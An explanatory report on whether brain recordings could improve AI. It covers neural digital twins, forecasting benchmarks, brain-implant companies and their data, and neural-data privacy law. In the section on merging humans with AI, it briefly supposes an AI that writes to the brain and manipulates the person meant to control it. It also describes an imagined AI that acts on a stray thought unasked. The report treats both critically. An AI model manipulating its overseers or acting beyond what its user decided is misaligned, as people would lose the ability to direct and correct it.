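score = *r* / *r*ₘₐₓ, where *r*ₘₐₓ = √(*S* / (*S* + *N*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the predicted response and the averaged real one, *S* is the variation that the stimulus causes, and *N* is the noise that averaging hasn't removed. A perfect model would reach *r*ₘₐₓ and score 1. If noise limits a perfect model to a correlation of 0.6, a model that reaches 0.42 scores 0.7. Squaring the score gives the share of the explainable variation that the model accounts for, so a model that scores 0.7 accounts for only 49 per cent of it.

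The correction also excludes much of the activity that would interest a researcher studying the basis of intelligence. If a mouse's attention wanders during one showing of a clip, or the clip reminds it of something, the resulting activity mostly counts as noise, and a model could get a perfect score without predicting any of it.

### A twin of mouse visual cortex

The best-known digital twin came from Tolias's group at Baylor, which also recorded the MICrONS mouse. The group recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice for *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. It trained the model's core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas, while the mice watched video. The result is a brain foundation model, a large model that researchers train on many recordings and then adapt to new animals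 or tasks.

Two extra components adjust for the direction of the mouse's gaze and for its arousal, which the model infers from running and pupil size. Removing either one lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent. On recordings from an earlier study, the new design scored 25 to 46 per cent higher than the previous best model. The researchers attribute their better results mainly to larger datasets, but both models had the same data in this comparison, so the design must have helped too.

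To test transfer, the group froze the core and fitted the other parts to four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of video from each mouse, the typical neuron's score passed 0.65 in all four. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The twin also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training data, including still photographs, flashing dots and moving patches of stripes. For the stripes, it passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of ordinary video, while models without the shared core again needed over an hour.

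The shared core was especially useful for the MICrONS mouse, because each of its recording sessions supplied only about 42 minutes of training data. The sessions' median scores rose from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76, which means the models accounted for 34–58 per cent of the explainable variation, up from 23–42 per cent.

Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a certain angle. The researchers also measured this preferred angle in about 30,000 real neurons and in their simulated counterparts. For the most selective neurons, about 11 per cent of the total, the real and simulated angles typically differed by 4 degrees. With a looser threshold for selectivity, which included 43 per cent of neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees.

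The twin also contained some information about anatomy, although nobody had trained it on anatomical data. A simple classifier using only a neuron's readout weights identified which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. It also identified the correct cell type out of 11 in 32 per cent of cases, against 9 per cent by chance. Cell types lie at different depths and deeper images are noisier, so the classifier could have been detecting image quality. The researchers tested for this and found that the weights still added information.

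These results are strong evidence that visual cortex has regularities that hold across mice and that a network can learn. However, they cover a narrow part of what a brain does, because the mice watched videos passively and the twin models only excitatory neurons in parts of the visual system.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

Much of the activity in visual cortex follows the video, which makes it easier to predict, but most of the brain is less closely tied to the senses. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets the more general task of predicting a brain's future activity from its past. It uses a recording of the larval zebrafish that Janelia, Harvard and Google are now mapping at the level of synapses. The recording covers 71,721 neurons, measured every 0.9 seconds for about two hours while the fish reacted to nine kinds of visual scene.

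A model receives either the last 4 measurements or the last 256 and must predict the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual brightness of each neuron, so lower is better. The benchmark uses one kind of scene only for testing.

Most of the models did better than simple rules, such as assuming that each neuron would stay at its recent average, but the rules were hard to beat at longer range. When models predicted half a minute ahead from only a few seconds of history, fewer than half of the runs beat a rule that repeated each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same scene. With several minutes of history, forecasts improved and most of the models performed about equally well.

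Among models that worked from each neuron's separate trace, those that combined information across neurons were not clearly better. This is surprising, because neurons drive one another. It suggests that the models were mostly extrapolating each neuron's own past activity and had learned little about how signals travel between cells. Errors were also unusually large in the pallium, which probably has a role in learning and memory and, if so, would be among the regions of most interest to AI researchers.

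The best human-designed model for short-range forecasts works directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. In *Aster*, Bicker (2026) reports that its error one step ahead was 0.0182, after 36 hours of training on 16 graphics processors. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program, runs each version and builds on the promising ones. According to Bicker, this method has since cut the error by about 3 per cent, to 0.0176. Bicker's AI agent matched the human design using less than a 190th of the computing power.

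It is unclear how good an error of 0.0176 is, because nobody knows how large an ideal model's error would be. Even an ideal model would make errors, since some brain activity is random and some has causes that the microscope can't detect, such as smells or slow chemical changes. The error could be mostly noise, or the model could be missing most of what is worth learning about the fish's brain.

### Enigma

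Tolias has since moved to Stanford University, where he helped found the Enigma Project, a much larger version of the mouse work that also includes primates. According to *Andreas Tolias* (Foresight Institute), he aims to decode the brain's algorithms for perception and cognition and to design AI that is smarter, more efficient and easier to interpret. Enigma is therefore one of the clearest cases of scientists collecting brain recordings partly to improve AI.

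Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models with about a billion parameters that learn from neural activity, video and behaviour together. The newer *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, also from Stanford, reports models with several billion parameters, trained on 128 graphics processors with recordings from more than 300 mice. It attributes the data, over 200 billion points, to MICrONS, but the MICrONS mouse accounts for only roughly 4 billion (about 8,000 neurons per session, in 14 sessions of 84 minutes, at about six images a second). Nearly all the data must therefore come from other animals.

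Mineault, quoted in Neurotech Futures, calls Enigma's planned dataset "the largest functional atlas ever collected". He also says a new generation of Neuropixels probes has quadrupled the rate of recording. There seems to be no published figure for Enigma's funding, so it is hard to say whether the project gets more data per dollar than, for example, Astera's planned recordings will.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

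On 2 November 2026, another group at Stanford announced a plan to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are funding it, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to disclose the sum.

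Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a project that will use two scanners. One is an fMRI machine that can locate brain activity to about a millimetre. Its 7-tesla magnet is more than twice as strong as those in most research scanners. The other is a MEG helmet, which measures activity faster but locates it less precisely, and lets the wearer move more naturally. The project has ten campaigns, each covering a different set of mental abilities. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The institute promises to make the data and models freely available to researchers.

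The plan works out at 140 hours of scanning per person, compared with an hour or two in a typical fMRI study. At an hour a week, a volunteer would need almost three years to finish. The laboratory would have to run about 2,800 hours of scans a year, or 11 hours every working day, across the two machines. That is possible, but it leaves little spare time if equipment breaks or volunteers drop out. The team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone, according to *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026).

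The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. One reason for doubt is its most ambitious idea, the super-resolution hypothesis. The institute proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". But many different patterns of firing among the tens of thousands of neurons in a cubic millimetre would produce the same signals in both scanners. The model would have to pick one, and researchers could check whether it was right only with electrodes inside someone's brain.

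The two scanners also can't record at the same time. To combine their data, the team must assume that a person's brain reacts the same way in both sessions. This assumption is reasonable for basic vision and hearing, but less so for memory, since a scene is no longer new the second time.

The project's stated purpose is to help neuroscience and medicine, with no promise of better AI. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford neuroscientist and computer scientist who works on it, told Chan that he wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. Neither scanner intervenes in the brain, though, so predictions about treatment would need separate tests in patients.

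### Meta's TRIBE

Technology companies have built models of the human brain too. In 2025, Meta's TRIBE won the Algonauts competition, in which teams predict people's fMRI responses to films. Meta's researchers trained it on scans of four people, taken while each spent dozens of hours watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films.

TRIBE passes a film's dialogue, sound and pictures through three existing AI models and uses brain scans to learn how the models' internal features correspond to activity in different parts of the brain. It doesn't learn to interpret films from the scans. It works because the AI models already represent films in a way that partly matches the brain's responses, so TRIBE mostly applies knowledge from AI to neuroscience. Accurate predictions from such a model don't show that brain data contain an algorithm that AI lacks.

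### How accuracy grows with data

The collections differ greatly in size and in what they sample. In the table, a value is the activity of one neuron at one moment. The figure of 3 billion is an estimate that assumes about six images a second.

| Collection | Subjects | Signal | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the mouse twin | 8 mice | About 66,000 neurons | Over 15 hours; about 3 billion values |
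| ZAPBench | 1 larval zebrafish | 71,721 neurons | About 2 hours; 565 million values |
| Enigma | More than 300 mice, and primates | Millions of neurons | Over 200 billion values |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project | About 100 people, planned | Blood flow and magnetic fields | About 14,000 hours |

More data improves the models, but with diminishing returns. For the MICrONS mouse, each session provided roughly 42 minutes of recordings. Using a shared core trained on more than 900 minutes from other animals, over twenty times as much data, raised the score by about 0.1. The comparison is rough because recordings from other mice are presumably less helpful than recordings from the same mouse, but it suggests that researchers will need far more data to explain most of the remaining variation.

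The kind of data also matters. Recording more neurons in one session gives a model more examples of how cells differ, but every neuron responds to the same videos. Adding new videos requires more hours of recording, and learning which patterns are general requires more animals. ZAPBench has excellent coverage of one fish, but it can't be used to test whether a model would work for another. In ZAPBench, giving a model a longer history improved distant forecasts but sometimes worsened the forecast of the next step, possibly because it left fewer separate training examples.

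Enigma's team is measuring how prediction error falls with computing power, model size and the number of recording sessions. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to do the same as its scans arrive. These measurements should show funders whether another year of recording is worth its cost. But they show only how well a model predicts, so a smooth fall in error wouldn't mean that the model was working more like the brain.

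All of these datasets are small compared with those used to train language models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is 75 times the number of values in Enigma's dataset. One brightness reading from one neuron also probably carries less useful information than a word.

How the human scans compare in size with Llama 3's training text depends on what one counts. If all 14,000 hours were fMRI, with an image every two seconds and about a million one-millimetre cubes in each image, the scans would contain about 30 trillion numbers, twice the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text. But most of those numbers would be almost the same as their neighbours, and because the blood signal changes slowly, the scans would capture only about 5 million clearly separate moments. If participants listened to speech the whole time,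 at 150 words a minute, they would hear 126 million words. Llama 3's training text contained roughly 90,000 times as many.

Brain recordings therefore can't replace text as the main training material for AI. They could still be useful if each hour of recording contains information that text lacks, such as how a brain processes a scene. Researchers have tested this by training AI systems partly on brain data.

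### Prediction without the brain's algorithm

ZAPBench calls the ability to predict a system's behaviour a fundamental test of understanding it. A model that can't predict a brain's activity has certainly missed something. Successful prediction is weaker evidence that a model works the way the brain does, because very different mechanisms can produce the same output. The core of the mouse twin combines filters that scan the video with a type of memory network from the 1990s, both standard machine-learning components. Gradient descent set their weights, and nothing in the training required the core to go through the same steps as a mouse's brain.

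*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. The three researchers, all at Google, had also worked on ZAPBench. They used a simulated zebrafish, so they knew the true circuit exactly. The circuit's 36 groups of neurons convert the motion of stripes on either side of the fish into swimming and turning. The researchers recorded the simulated activity under four patterns of motion, used three for training and kept the fourth for a final test. They then had an AI system search for the program that best predicted the activity.

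The winning program was nearly ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the three familiar patterns, but much worse on the fourth. Its mechanism was also wrong. In the true circuit, one layer of neurons receives its signals from an earlier layer. The program largely replaced those signals with connections among the later neurons, so it relied on their past activity instead of processing what the fish saw.

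The researchers reran the search with data on which connections existed, but not on how strong they were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. This time the best program handled the unfamiliar pattern and recovered the correct signs and relative strengths of the connections. Its overall error in estimating the circuit's connections fell more than thirtyfold. This result supports collecting wiring maps and recordings from the same animal, as the zebrafish project is doing.

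In another test, they ran the true circuit without information about what the fish was seeing, and it predicted activity less accurately than a simple average of recent activity did. A forecasting benchmark that withholds this information can therefore rank a correct model below a crude one.

The simulation was a favourable case because it was small and the researchers could observe every part of it, whereas real recordings are noisy and incomplete. The search also used hints about how the circuit's layers were organised, which would be harder to provide for most of the cortex. The negative result is more likely to carry over to real brains than the positive one, because a model can find more misleading shortcuts in a larger, noisier system.

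Some neuroscientists also worry that a correct model might be too complicated to understand. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that these models can transfer between animals because populations of neurons share patterns of collective activity, somewhat as different texts share a grammar. But it also questions whether anyone will be able to compress a model with a huge number of parameters into something like Newton's laws. This matters less for AI than for science, because engineers could copy a useful component without fully understanding it, though they would still need to know which component to copy.

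### Experiments on the twin

Supporters of digital twins reply that a twin can help researchers find an explanation even if it isn't one itself. A mouse gets tired, and a recording session lasts an hour or two, but researchers can show a twin millions of images, repeat each test without noise and continue after the animal is dead. Tolias's group describes the number of possible experiments as "essentially unlimited". Mineault and colleagues propose analyzing a twin with the methods that AI researchers use to interpret their own networks, then building what they find into AI systems.

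This already works for some questions. Researchers can use a twin to find the image that should excite a certain neuron most, then show that image to the mouse and see whether the neuron responds. Each success is evidence for the model, because the image was new to both the twin and the mouse. The close match in preferred angles is another reason to trust a twin on simple questions about what a neuron responds to.

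Researchers may be able to run unlimited experiments on the twin, but it contains limited information. Its predictions are reliable only under conditions similar to those in which researchers have checked it, and unchecked experiments could all repeat the same error. At a score of 0.65, the twin also misses more than half of the explainable variation, which could include whatever is most distinctive about how the brain works.

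Each simulated neuron in the mouse twin receives its input from the core and sends nothing to the other neurons, so researchers can't use the twin to test how switching off one neuron affects the rest. The twin can help show what visual neurons represent, but not how they produce those representations together. To study that, researchers need models whose parts correspond to real cells and connections, and experiments that stimulate real neurons, as Astera plans to do.

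A twin of this kind also can't reveal the brain's learning algorithm. Gradient descent set its weights, regardless of how the mouse's brain learns, and they stay fixed after training. A model of learning would have to predict how neurons' responses change as an animal gains experience. To train one, researchers would need to record from the same neurons for days or weeks while the animal learned something.

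## Brain implants and the data companies collect

Some brain implants already record from the same patch of tissue for months or years while people learn to use them, which is close to what researchers would need to study how brains learn. These implants are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which link a computer to the brain to read signals from it or write signals into it. Companies develop them mainly for people who have lost movement, speech or sight, so the recordings are by-products of medical devices, and surgeons place the electrodes according to patients' needs.

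### Who has raised how much

PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing across 31 companies up to late November 2026. Five of those companies received about two-thirds of that money.

| Company | Index total | Company's own figure | Main device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $1.24 billion | $1.135 billion in its last three rounds | Electrode threads in the cortex |
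| Science Corporation | $703 million | Over $900 million | Implant in the retina |
| Precision Neuroscience | $405 million | $430 million | Electrode film on the brain's surface |
| Synchron | $325 million | $345 million | Electrodes in a blood vessel |
| Merge Labs | $252 million | No separate total | Ultrasound and added proteins, in early research |

The index probably understates the total, because it leaves out some rounds that might overlap with others. The gap is largest for Science, whose founder, Max Hodak, used to be Neuralink's president. Cooley, the law firm that advised Science, put the company's total at about $490 million in March 2026 in *Science Corporation Closes $230 Million Series C* (2026). Science raised another $400 million in November, bringing its total to more than $900 million, according to Dina's *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*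 (2026). The figures for Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, agree except for an extra $110 million in the index, which comes from older filings and a later addition to one of the rounds that Neuralink announced.

In 2026, Science, Merge Labs and Precision together raised $1.13 billion, more than two and a half times the BRAIN Initiative's budget for the year. But much of this money will pay for trials, factories and sales rather than brain data. Science's first product, PRIMA, is a chip that sends signals into the retina of people with macular degeneration and doesn't record from the brain. It is already available in Germany. Investors are mostly betting on medicine. In *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders*, Alexander mentions a possible market of $400 billion in the United States alone.

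The Chinese government directly backs the country's BCI industry. In the summer of 2025, seven government bodies published a plan that called for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three world-class companies by 2030. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that on 13 March 2026 China's regulator approved an implant from Neuracle for adults with spinal-cord injuries in the neck. Neuralink's and Synchron's implants were still in trials then. PL Neuro's index lists at least eight Chinese companies. They have raised about $820 million, nearly three-quarters of it in 2026.

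### Four kinds of device

To implant Neuralink's device, a surgeon removes a circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the brain area that controls voluntary movement. Each electrode sits close enough to neurons to detect single spikes. When the user tries to move, software turns the resulting activity into movements of a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 participants in January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported more than 30 by November. American regulators had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. In a separate study, Neuralink is trying to restore speech.

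The number of electrodes hasn't changed much since 2021, when Neuralink described a chip that could record from 1,024 at once. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* quotes Musk promising in January 2026 that a new version with "3X capability" would be ready later in the year. The company's updates through October don't announce its release. They do report that in June 2026 surgeons first inserted the threads straight through the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane, instead of cutting it open. This change may matter more than the new version for reaching large numbers of people.

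Precision lays its electrodes on top of the brain. Its film also has 1,024 of them, but each picks up the combined voltage of many neurons. Experts in *"The brain can recover"* (Dina, 2026) say that surface devices carry less risk of infection and scarring, while electrodes inside the tissue can read single neurons and so might be more accurate. American regulators have cleared the film for up to 30 days of use, so most of its recordings are short. The company's atlas, published in October 2026, combines more than 180 hours of data from 70 patients at 12 medical centres, or about two and a half hours per patient. According to *Precision's Brain Atlas* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), the atlas is meant to be "functionally complete" but not anatomically complete. The atlas covers far more brain areas than Neuralink's data, but over a far shorter time.

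Synchron implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck into a large blood vessel beside the motor cortex. The vessel wall and the distance blur the signal, so the device detects the rough intention to move rather than the activity of single cells. The company's early trials in Australia and the United States involved ten people.

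Merge Labs wants to replace electrodes. Its founders plan to add proteins to the brain that would signal what neurons are doing, so that an ultrasound scanner could detect the activity from a distance. Nobody has recorded from a person in this way yet. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound can image most of the brain at a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. That is still too coarse to separate neighbouring neurons. The founders haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain. The article presumes they would use gene therapy, but says that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

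Ultrasound without added proteins is further along, but it measures blood flow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows the blood vessels of a living person's brain through an intact skull, but this imaging doesn't yet record thought. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery.

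Aleph criticises its rivals, saying that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. The share is much smaller when counted in neurons. If each of Neuralink's electrodes picked up three neurons, the implant would record about one in every 28 million. Adding participants doesn't extend coverage to many more brain areas, because nearly all of them have their electrodes in areas that control movement or speech.

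### From 200 million bits a second to about 10

Implants collect far more data than their users can express with them. Neuralink has published the figures for its own device, which measures the voltage at each electrode 20,000 times a second and stores each measurement in 10 bits:

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 204.8 million bits per second

The implant has to discard or compress more than 99 per cent of what it measures, because its radio can send only about 1 million bits per second and the device has to run on very little power. According to imec, a Belgian chip research centre, handling more data produces more heat, and even small rises in temperature can permanently damage neurons.

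Researchers usually measure how well someone controls a cursor by having them click on highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has *N* squares, the rate is

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for about 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record, announced in October 2026, is 11.32 bits per second, or about seven correct clicks every six seconds. Tesla North gives 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse. The implant therefore already lets someone who can't move their hands do this task about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse.

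Between these extremes is the information in the spikes themselves. Suppose each electrode follows one neuron that fires ten times a second at random, and the implant notes for every millisecond whether it fired. The chance of a spike in any millisecond is *p* = 0.01, and the average information is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.08 bits

That comes to about 81 bits per second for one neuron and 83,000 for 1,024 of them.

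| Stage | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Raw voltages | 204.8 million |
| Radio link | About 1 million |
| Spike times (estimate) | About 83,000 |
| Cursor control (record) | 11.32 |

The raw rate is a poor measure of how much an AI system could learn from the data. Electrodes that recorded only electrical noise would produce the same 204.8 million bits per second. The control rate could understate how much an AI system could learn, because the software extracts from the spikes only what it needs to move a cursor.

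There is some evidence that implants could record a good deal more information than they do now. In a January 2026 preprint, *The curse of dimensionality in motor cortex*, Neuralink's researchers estimated how many independent patterns are needed to summarise activity in the motor cortex. The estimate kept rising as they included more neurons, whereas many neuroscientists had expected a small, fixed number. Additional electrodes therefore probably still add something new, though it may be noise or have no bearing on behaviour. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant transferred more than 200 bits per second. However, that test measured how well the implant could detect sequences of tones played to sheep, so it is weak evidence of how fast a person could express intentions.

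The decoded part of the data has almost no value to AI developers. If Neuralink's participants had controlled a cursor at record speed for all of the 50,000 hours the company has collected, their clicks would amount to about 255 megabytes, less than a typical film download. AI companies can already get enormous numbers of clicks and typed words from people using ordinary computers. The recordings would be useful for general AI only if the undecoded part contained something that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as how a person weighs options before acting. Motor cortex is a poor place to look for that, because much of the weighing happens elsewhere in the brain.

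### Brain foundation models

Companies have a strong reason to collect large amounts of data because decoders stop working well as electrodes shift, scar tissue forms and neurons drop out of range. In Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, many of the electrode threads slipped out of the tissue within weeks of surgery. When decoding gets worse, users have to recalibrate the system repeatedly by imagining set movements.

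Neuralink's solution is a brain foundation model. The company trained an encoder, a network that turns raw activity into a more useful summary, on 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them without labels for what the person was trying to do. Łysoń (2026) writes in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that the company gathered the recordings from trial participants over more than two years and left much of the material unused for a long time. Decoders using the encoder worked for weeks without recalibration, and one set the 11.32-bit record.

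Academic groups are finding similar benefits. *From Minutes to Days* used week-long recordings from hospital patients with electrodes in their brains, over a hundred times as much data as typical speech experiments provide. Each doubling of the data improved decoding by about the same amount. *MEG-XL* reports that a model pretrained on MEG recordings could learn to decode words from about one hour of a new person's data, while earlier methods needed about fifty hours.

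| Collection | People | Signal | Hours | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Roughly 21 to 30 | Spikes, mainly in motor cortex | 50,000 | About 2,000 hours |
| Precision | 70 | Surface voltage, many areas | Over 180 | About 2.5 hours |
| Hemispheric | Over 100,000 | EEG | 250,000 | About 2.5 hours |
| Meta | 9 | MEG | 90 | 10 hours |

Hemispheric, an Israeli start-up, has recorded the most people and the most hours by far. Dina (2026), in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*, reports that the company's model, Descartes, has 6 billion parameters. It interprets a 15-minute EEG session to help doctors assess conditions such as depression and Alzheimer's disease. Because EEG is coarse, Descartes may learn very little about how neural circuits compute, though it may learn a lot about how people differ.

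Neuralink's collection is the most interesting for studying learning because it follows the same people for so long. New recipients have to learn to control their implants, and the electrodes record the whole process. It is hard to tell, however, whether a signal changed because the brain learned or because an electrode moved. *NeuroLens* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model meant to separate the two. In mice and humans, its decoding stayed more stable over time than that of the best earlier methods. If the model can remove the effects of electrode movement, researchers could use implants to watch human learning over months. They would still see only how learning affects firing, in a few thousand cells at most, and would have to infer how the synapses had changed.

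### Do companies plan to train general AI on the recordings?

Neuralink, Precision, Hemispheric and Meta have publicly described training software to read brains. They have not announced that they train general-purpose AI on their recordings, although some researchers have proposed doing so. As with TRIBE, AI is currently helping neuroscience more than the reverse. For example, Meta fine-tuned language models on brain data for Brain2Qwerty v2, which works out what volunteers are typing. The models could already predict which words are likely to come next, which helps with decoding, and the fine-tuning taught them to use brain data as input. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that this made them better at anything else.

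*OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* mentions that Synchron is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on foundation models that would learn from large amounts of brain data. Synchron has called its planned model a foundation model of human cognition. Ten people with 16 electrodes each, all beside the motor cortex, can't supply the data for such a model, so the company would need many more patients or recordings from elsewhere.

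Conduit is a start-up that records brain activity without surgery. Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI to join it in July 2026, writes in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that Conduit is collecting "immense quantities" of recordings to turn thoughts into text. She predicts that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to accept thoughts encoded by Conduit as direct input. This would give users a new way to instruct AI, but it wouldn't necessarily make the AI more intelligent.

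Precision's founders see the data as central to their business. Co-founder Benjamin Rapoport describes a whole-brain interface as more fundamentally "a data milestone" than a hardware one. Neuralink's results support his view on decoding, since they show that more data help a great deal even with the same electrodes. But data from 70 people can't make up for the missing activity of neurons that nobody recorded.

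### OpenAI, Merge Labs and the merger argument

OpenAI has a direct financial interest in brain implants. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs' first funding round of $252 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder of Merge, though OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says he is involved "in a personal capacity". OpenAI hasn't published the size of its stake. According to The AI Report's *OpenAI Leads $250M Investment in Sam Altman's Brain-Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs*, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI invested the most in the round. TechInformed gives a valuation of roughly $850 million. If that includes the new money, the round's investors together own about 30 per cent of Merge, and OpenAI must own less than that.

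OpenAI's stated reason is that BCIs will become a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. It also promises to work with Merge on "scientific foundation models", meaning AI for research in biology, neuroscience and engineering. The announcement doesn't mention using brain recordings to train OpenAI's own models. However, OpenAI makes general AI and would be working with a company that might collect a large amount of brain data, and a later agreement could change how the two companies use that data.

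Some of the people involved also have the larger aim of joining human and machine intelligence. Vance explains in *The Merge* that Silicon Valley calls this "the Merge". Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for once AI surpassed them. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that a device linking people to AI is "equally important as AGI itself".

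Musk argues that people communicate too slowly to keep directing AI. A computer can exchange billions of bits per second, while a person speaks or types a few dozen at most. As AI gets faster, he expects waiting for human instructions to become a growing burden, so that AI systems end up making most decisions alone. If people could communicate with AI at closer to its own speed, they could keep directing it, and it would have more information about what they want. In 2024 Musk said that implants might reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). As of 2026, the record for controlling a cursor with Neuralink's implant is 11.32 bits per second.

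The slow progress may have little to do with the electrodes. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that people act at about 10 bits per second in almost everything they do, from typing to playing video games, though their senses take in around a billion. If they are right, the limit is the speed of thought, and most of a faster implant's capacity would go unused. Musk's supporters could answer that these figures measure deliberate choices, and that a brain might transmit images or impressions much faster than words. Even if it can, a person can oversee an AI only by understanding what it is doing, and an implant that reads intentions doesn't speed up understanding.

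To speed that up, an implant would also have to write to the brain. This is the most serious danger in the plan, because an AI that could put information directly into someone's mind could also manipulate the person who was supposed to be controlling it. At present people can at least look away from a screen or ask a colleague. A merger would help people keep control only if the AI were already trustworthy, and then there would be much less need for the merger.

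Competition is another problem. For some years after computers surpassed the best chess players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Chess programs then became so strong that the human partner contributed almost nothing. If the same happens with AI in general, companies that keep a person in the loop will be slower than those that don't, however good the connection is. Individuals would also face pressure. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) notes that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

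Timing is another problem with the idea. AI is advancing quickly, while only a few dozen people have Neuralink's implant and Blania says Merge's technology will probably take many years. Even if a merger would eventually work, people will probably have to solve the main problems of controlling advanced AI without it.

A more modest version of the argument is more convincing. An interface that detected confusion or disapproval could stop an AI agent before it did something its user didn't want. But reading thoughts can also weaken users' control. In one of Bashkansky's imagined scenes from 2027, a woman making coffee briefly thinks about a job candidate she will meet the next day, and her AI starts preparing for the meeting unasked. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, but it would remove the chance that speaking and typing give people to decide which of their thoughts should have consequences.

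### Consent, ownership and mental privacy

Researchers have shown that implants can pick up words a person never meant to say. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in their motor cortex. When the participants imagined saying sentences, the software correctly identified up to 74 per cent of the words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It also detected some numbers while they silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers to themselves.

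The software decoded free-ranging thought poorly, so it is far from a general mind-reader. The Stanford group also tested two safeguards. For one, the group trained the decoder to ignore inner speech. For the other, it kept the decoder locked until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which the decoder recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. Both safeguards work on the decoder, so they don't protect the stored recordings. A company that keeps those recordings could apply a better decoder years later and learn things that neither it nor the participant knew they contained.

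This makes consent difficult. Neuralink's participants agreed to trials of a device that would let them use a computer, and the company later found a new use for recordings still on its servers. That use was close to the original purpose because it improved the same device, but training general AI would be much further from it. People can hardly give informed consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet, and someone whose implant is their best means of communication isn't in a strong position to refuse new terms. Withdrawing consent later is only partly effective, because a company can delete a person's recordings but any model it has already trained on them will still reflect that data.

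Several American states now explicitly protect neural data. Colorado and California changed their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California lets people limit how companies use their neural data and ask them to delete it, while Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing it. But Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. Both states also exempt much of the data from medical research on people. These laws therefore protect someone who buys an EEG headset more than a participant in an implant trial, whose recordings are far more detailed.

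Trial participants rely on the older rules for medical research, which require informed consent and ethics committee review. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals and insurers, but often not a device company that has received the data with the patient's permission. In September 2025 three US senators introduced the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to regulate neural data. European law is stricter in principle. It treats health data as a special category that companies may process only with explicit consent or on a few other grounds, including scientific research.

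Chile has gone furthest in regulating brain data. It added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the EEG recordings of a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which is non-binding.

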